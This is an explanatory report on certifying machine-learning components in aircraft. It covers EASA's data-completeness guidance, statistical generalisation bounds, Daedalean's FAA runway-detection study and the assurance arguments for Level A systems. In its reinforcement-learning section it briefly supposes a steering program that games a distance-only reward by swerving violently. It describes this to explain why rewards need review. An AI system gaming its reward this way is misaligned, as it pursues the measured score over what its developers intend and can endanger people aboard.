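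The EU paid for a project to find better tools. Machine Learning Application Approval (MLEAP) ran from May 2022 to May 2024 with a budget of €1.475 million, according to EASA's slides on the project. The partners were the French testing laboratory LNE, Airbus Protect and the company Numalis. Their first task was data completeness and representativeness. EASA took four methods from the project's interim report into its 2024 guidance:

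- **Principal component analysis** compresses the data into two or three dimensions so that people can look at them on a plot. Dense clusters or empty areas may indicate that the set is incomplete.
- **Graph-based analysis** goes through the combinations of features in a data set and shows which patterns account for 25, 50, 75 or 100 per cent of it. It suits data with few dimensions, such as the five conditions above, but not raw images.
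- **Entropy-based analysis** measures how complex the samples are. A region of great complexity probably needs more examples than it has.
- **Sample-wise similarity analysis** compares two data sets, such as the training and test sets, to see whether they have the same characteristics.

All of these can reveal a problem, but none can rule one out. A gap in five-dimensional data may not be visible when the data are projected onto two dimensions. EASA also says that the principal component plot should be evenly filled, but a representative sample of approaches would have many points in ordinary weather and few elsewhere. Evening out the plot would therefore make the data set more complete but less representative. If the training and test sets both come from flights in southern Europe, they will closely resemble each other even though both lack snow.

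According to EASA, the project found that developers must assess completeness case by case with several methods and tools, and that most cases require extensive work and judgement by experts. EASA's 2024 guidance set no general pass mark for any of the four methods, and EASA expected the project's final report to supply criteria for how and when to use them. For now, a claim that a data set is complete depends largely on the judgement of the people who defined the ODD and examined the plots.

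### Where the rules stand in December 2026

None of this guidance is binding yet, but EASA can apply its 2024 concept paper to a particular aircraft project by writing it into that project's documents.

EASA is developing the binding rules in two stages. On 10 November 2025 it published a Notice of Proposed Amendment, NPA 2025-07, with detailed specifications for trustworthy AI. According to EASA's page for the proposal, it responds to the EU's AI Act. Its data requirements closely follow those in the concept paper. Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* quotes EASA as saying that organisations will have to define the operational domain and ensure that training, validation and test data accurately represent it. They will also need traceability, independence between the sets, quality controls, labelling where necessary and continuing verification. The proposal does not allow systems to keep learning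 in service.

The public comment period closed in March 2026. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reported on 10 September that EASA had not yet responded to the comments. A second proposal will apply the general rules to individual fields of aviation.

EASA published a proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper on 3 June 2026 and invited comments until 12 August (EASA, 2026). The new issue adds reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error, and symbolic AI, which reasons from stored knowledge. It also covers advanced automation, where the person using the system may be remote or absent. These additions affect how data is treated, because a system that learns by trial and error needs scenarios to practise in more than it needs labelled images.

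*When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blog post on the opening chapters, reports that the text applies the tests of correctness, completeness and representativeness to scenarios and stored knowledge as well as to training data. According to the same post, EASA now calls the operational domain and the ODD a "proxy" for traceability. Developers cannot trace an output to a rule, so they show that it arose within conditions for which they had prepared the system. That is a much weaker link, since a network can be wrong well inside its domain. In a paper for a conference of aviation authorities in September, EASA (2026) also conceded that it may be hard to describe the behaviour of such systems fully by passing requirements down from level to level.

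In its 2024 concept paper, EASA expected industry to supply much of the missing detail. Industry standards were to settle how developers define the parameters of an ODD. EASA also said it would need to refine its guidance on data quality as the joint SAE and EUROCAE committee made progress with its standard, ED-324/ARP6983, which is still a draft.

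## How much assurance good data can give

A team that has met all of EASA's data requirements still has to show how well its network will perform on images that nobody has collected. The team can estimate this statistically, but the estimate is good enough for some aircraft functions and much too weak for others.

### What a generalisation bound promises

A generalisation bound limits how much worse a network can perform in service than it did on the developers' data. *Neural Network Based Runway Landing Guidance for General Aviation Autoland* (Balduzzi, Ferrari Bravo et al., 2021), a report that Daedalean's staff wrote for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), gives the usual form, in which the network's true error is less than its measured error plus a margin ε, with probability at least 1 − δ. This probability is over the data sets the team might have collected. If δ is 0.001,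 at most about one data set in a thousand would lead the team to underestimate the true error by more than ε.

In the simplest case, developers have finished training the network and each of its answers in the test is either right or wrong. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in probability theory, then gives

P(true error rate ≥ measured error rate + ε) ≤ e^(−2nε²),

where n is the number of test images. With 10,000 images, the right-hand side falls to 0.001 when ε is about 0.019. So if a runway detector misses 2 per cent of the runways in the test, the team can be 99.9 per cent confident that the true rate is below about 3.9 per cent.

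The formula holds for a network of any size, trained by any method, as long as developers fixed the network before the test. If they test twenty networks and keep the best, the inequality has to hold for all twenty at once, and the margin grows to about 2.2 percentage points. This is a small increase, but it is valid only if they count every network they tried.

It is harder to make each image an independent draw from the distribution of conditions the aircraft will meet in service. A bound computed from summer approaches in Switzerland does not apply to winter approaches in Norway. Even when the distribution is right, the bound covers only the average error, so the detector could still miss the runway on every approach with severe glare.

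Some bounds are calculated from the training data and a measure of the network's complexity, so they need no separate test set. Balduzzi and colleagues find that these bounds are currently far too weak. They cite a network that correctly classified 65 per cent of validation images from ImageNet, a public collection of labelled photographs. The bound guaranteed only a little over 5 per cent accuracy. They recommend measuring performance on large evaluation sets and using the complexity-based bounds to look for networks too complex for their data.

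### Proving that failures are rare

Aviation sets its targets as failure rates per flight hour, and these are far smaller than a percentage point. Hoeffding's inequality is poorly suited to that scale because a margin of 1 in 100,000 would require about 35 billion images.

A team can do better if it observes no failures at all. If failures occur at a constant rate of λ per hour, the probability of getting through T hours without one is e^(−λT). For 95 per cent confidence that the rate is below λ, this probability must be no more than 0.05, so

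T ≥ ln 20 / λ ≈ 3/λ.

To show a failure rate below 1 in 100,000 hours, the limit for major failures, the team needs about 300,000 hours without a failure. If one failure occurs, it needs about 474,000 hours. Showing a rate below 1 in a billion hours, the limit for catastrophic failures, takes about 3 billion failure-free hours, which is 300 times the lifetime flying of the 100-aircraft fleet used earlier to derive that limit. Better data may produce a better network, but the team still needs the same number of hours to show that the network meets the limit.

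Nobody could test ordinary software for that long either, and DO-178C relies on evidence of correctness instead. Developers who know that their detector makes mistakes can use evidence about the process differently, to support the assumptions behind the statistics. They can justify applying the bound only with records showing that nobody trained on the test set and that its images came from the right conditions.

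Balduzzi and colleagues' comparison of the W-shaped process with DO-178C reflects this change. They supplement the standard's reviews of low-level requirements with reviews of the training and validation data, and its structural coverage analysis with an analysis of how well the test data cover the operating conditions. They still attach data requirements to a piece of software or hardware, because nobody could independently verify an item that had only data requirements.

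Video frames also provide less evidence than the same number of independent images. Daedalean's camera takes six images a second, and Balduzzi and colleagues found that about three seconds must pass before the network's errors are effectively uncorrelated, so 10,000 consecutive images provide only as much evidence as about 560 independent ones. As a rough guide, this widens the Hoeffding margin from 1.9 to about 8 percentage points. The margin may be even wider if the errors depend mainly on the runway, since the team collected its data at just 14 airports.

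### How a system can be safer than its network

A system with these numbers can still be safe, because missing a runway in one image does little harm if the system finds it in the next. Cima and colleagues' safety assessment therefore includes tracking over time, the detection of unfamiliar inputs and the division of assurance levels between components.

The landing system in the FAA study shows how such components work together. One network finds the runway in the camera image. A second receives a small crop around the runway and extracts six numbers that describe the runway's geometry, such as where its edges appear to meet. Conventional software uses these numbers and the runway's width, taken from a database, to calculate the aircraft's position, then smooths the result over time. Daedalean designed the system for daylight and good visibility, from 2 to 0.3 nautical miles before the runway.

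The tracking software keeps following a runway until the first network has missed it in several consecutive images. If the network misses it in 10 per cent of images, Balduzzi and colleagues calculate that the chance of losing the runway over five minutes is about 1.6 per cent when five consecutive misses end the track, and about 1 in 6 million when it takes ten.

This calculation assumes that misses in different images are independent. Ten images span only 1.7 seconds, but the second network's errors remain correlated for three seconds. If the first network's misses came in three-second blocks at the same average rate, the system would almost certainly lose the runway at least once in the five minutes. Balduzzi and colleagues say a complete assessment would have to include such correlations.

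Tracking also removes random false detections, which seldom line up from one image to the next, but not those caused by real objects that look like runways. During the flight tests, the system briefly tracked a river whose two bridges resembled the ends of a runway. Looking at such an object for longer does not help, as with the traffic cone that a network mistook for a helicopter.

The smoothing filter combines each new position estimate with a prediction of how the aircraft moves. It is designed for errors that average out to zero and are unrelated over time, so it cannot remove a constant error. On one approach, a slightly wrong runway width in the database made the system underestimate its distance and height.

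Out-of-distribution detection is meant to recognise inputs outside the conditions the bound covers, so that the system can withhold its guidance. Daedalean's design checks for these inputs in two ways. Conventional software compares properties such as brightness and contrast with fixed limits. The system also uses four versions of the second network, trained from different random starting weights, and rejects an image if their combined uncertainty is too high. Disagreement between the four adds to that uncertainty.

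The developers tested the second check on image crops without a runway that the first network had let through during earlier flights. At the chosen threshold, precision was 0.986 and recall was 0.964, so the check sometimes rejected valid images and sometimes accepted invalid ones. The check relies on the networks being uncertain about unfamiliar images. But networks with the same structure and training data may all be confidently wrong about the same image, and Balduzzi and colleagues say developers must justify the assumption that the networks fail differently. The test also covered only a kind of bad input that the team had already encountered.

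### What the FAA study measured

The FAA released the study on 23 May 2022, according to AVweb (2022). The flight tests had taken place in Florida on 31 March 2021, when a Cessna 182 made eighteen approaches over two flights with FAA staff present. Out-of-distribution detection was off because Daedalean had not finished it.

On the first approach, the system began giving guidance 1.9 nautical miles out and stayed within 0.3 degrees of the GPS track for most of the descent. It performed well on every approach to one runway absent from its training data, despite severe glare. On another unseen runway, it succeeded in two of four attempts. In the other two, a parallel runway came into view first and the system failed to lock on to the right one, but its uncertainty was high enough that it gave no guidance. FAA pilots reported that in the evening it did not detect a runway they could see. At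 least one of the evening approaches was well outside the system's operating limits.

AVweb's summary describes the system's performance as robust on both familiar and unfamiliar runways. That is fair for most of the approaches, but there were few of them. Even eighteen flawless approaches would show, with 95 per cent confidence, only that the system's failure rate is below about 15 per cent.

The image data provide more evidence. Daedalean developed the second network with over 200,000 labelled real images and 30,000 synthetic ones. Partly because of the cost, it used validation sets instead of collecting a test set. The table gives results from partway through training for one of the six outputs, the position of the near end of the runway in the image.

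| Validation images | Median error (pixels) | 95th percentile of error (pixels) | Errors within one reported standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random real images held back from training | 1.6 | 18.3 | 76% |
| Runways absent from training | 17.3 | 312.5 | 27% |

Some of the random images were near-duplicates of training images, taken a fraction of a second apart. On unseen runways, the median error was more than ten times as large. The network was also overconfident there. Fewer errors fell within one standard deviation than the 68 per cent or so expected from accurate uncertainty estimates. The smoothing filter and the out-of-distribution check both depend on these estimates, so overconfidence can affect them too.

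Balduzzi and colleagues still calculate a generalisation bound to show the method. They assume that a test set of a million images would have given the same results as the validation data, and they exclude one runway because its errors were strongly biased. Under these conditions, the average error in each output lies within about 0.03 of the measured value, in units of the network's reported uncertainty. Allowing for the three-second correlation would widen that margin about fourfold.

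Collecting a million images would take about 46 hours of flight with a runway in view, and 20 annotators would need roughly six weeks to label them. An aviation company could afford this. But the bound covers the average and spread of the errors, while safety depends mostly on rare, large errors. The team can estimate those only by assuming that errors follow a normal distribution, and its plots show the errors departing from that distribution mainly at the extremes.

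The W-shaped process helped Balduzzi and colleagues find serious gaps, such as poor performance on unseen runways and a lack of desert backgrounds, but without a test set it could not deliver a performance guarantee. They nonetheless conclude that the process leads to such guarantees and that their study contains all the elements of a complete safety assessment, although limited in scope, which is more than their results support. Daedalean, whose staff evaluated the process, also helped devise it, and the report states that it does not represent FAA policy.

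### Where EASA sets the limit

The assurance a network needs depends on whether someone can catch its mistakes. Balduzzi and colleagues assign the landing system's guidance function to Level C when the system only advises a pilot, who can see the runway and correct the approach. They assign it to Level A when the system flies the aircraft without a pilot, because an undetected error could cause the aircraft to fly into the ground.

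EASA drew its limit between those two uses in the 2024 concept paper. It excluded Level A and Level B items for supervised learning, and allowed unsupervised learning, which uses unlabelled data, only at Level D. The draft standard ED-324 has the same ceiling, which is reasonable given the hours of testing required. A large programme could perhaps accumulate the 300,000 failure-free hours that correspond to Level C, but Level B would take about 30 million.

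### Data as one premise among several

Research sponsored by the FAA is exploring how developers might argue for a Level A system. Paul, Prince and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System*, consider a hypothetical system that uses camera images to keep an aircraft on the runway's centreline after touchdown. They build their argument on the Overarching Properties, which the FAA and NASA are considering as a basis for approving software that existing standards do not suit. There are three:

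- **Intent:** the defined behaviour is correct and complete with respect to the behaviour that people want.
- **Correctness:** the implementation matches the defined behaviour under foreseeable operating conditions.
- **Innocuity:** any part of the implementation that the defined behaviour does not require has no unacceptable impact.

Developers support each property with premises and provide evidence for each premise. Under Intent, the development data must suit the foreseeable operating conditions. Under Correctness, developers must verify the network with separate qualification data. Other premises concern the written requirements, the training process, the safety assessment and the components that receive the network's output.

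Paul and colleagues compare low-level requirements to the algorithm that the network learns from its training data, a view close to that of Dmitriev and colleagues. Yet the one low-level requirement they write for the network is about the training data, which must include every known, non-malicious variation that could affect the output. This requirement doesn't cover variations that nobody has thought of.

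The results from the example network also suggest a limit to what more data can do. Its training set contained about 179,000 simulated images of one runway, divided almost equally between morning, afternoon, overcast and night. Its error score was between 2.7 and 3.7 in the three daytime conditions but 15.7 at night. A network trained only on night images did even worse at night, with a score of 21.6, so a shortage of night images relative to the other conditions does not explain the weakness. The images were reduced to 8 by 16 pixels, which may leave too little information after dark.

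For Innocuity, Paul and colleagues accept that a network may give a wrong answer for an ordinary image and have no way to detect the mistake. They therefore use three units, with cameras on the nose and both wings. The flight management system must announce a failure when all three outputs disagree for ten consecutive cycles.

Suppose each unit is wrong once in 1,000 uses. If their failures are independent, all three are wrong together once in a billion uses. If just 1 per cent of each unit's failures have a cause that affects all three, they are wrong together at least once in 100,000 uses. Glare or a gap in shared training data could be such a cause. If it made all three units wrong in the same way, their outputs would agree and the system would raise no alarm.

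Paul and colleagues list among their open questions how to quantify a network's probability of failure and how to test whether data represent complex operating conditions. Their method shows developers where they need evidence on both, but not how to obtain it.

### Learning without a fixed data set

Reinforcement learning, which EASA's proposed 2026 guidance covers, makes it harder to base assurance on data. Training adjusts the program through trial and error, usually in a simulator, to increase a numerical reward.

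A program learning to steer an aircraft along the centreline would produce its own training data by steering. Its early attempts might run off the runway, and later ones would mostly stay near the middle. Developers therefore have no fixed data set to check for completeness before training starts, and have to assure the simulator and the reward instead. If the reward depends only on distance from the centreline, the program may learn to swerve violently to get back to it. Developers can review the reward like a requirement because it is a written statement of what they want, but it doesn't specify which actions the program will choose.

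Once developers stop changing the trained program, they can use the statistical methods again. A test of 10,000 independent simulated landings gives the same margin of 1.9 percentage points, and 300,000 simulated hours may be feasible. But these results apply only to the distribution of conditions in the simulator. If the simulator models braking on a wet runway incorrectly, running it for longer will not reveal the mistake.

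Developers train large language models on huge collections of general text, which they did not gather to cover any aircraft's operating conditions. EASA's 2024 concept paper places these models under hybrid AI, which combines several approaches, and leaves that category to later guidance. A team could still define a narrow use, freeze the model and test it on independent examples of that use. It would also need to show that the training text did not contain those examples, which may be impossible if another company trained the model. Almost all the statistical assurance would come from the test data rather than the training data.
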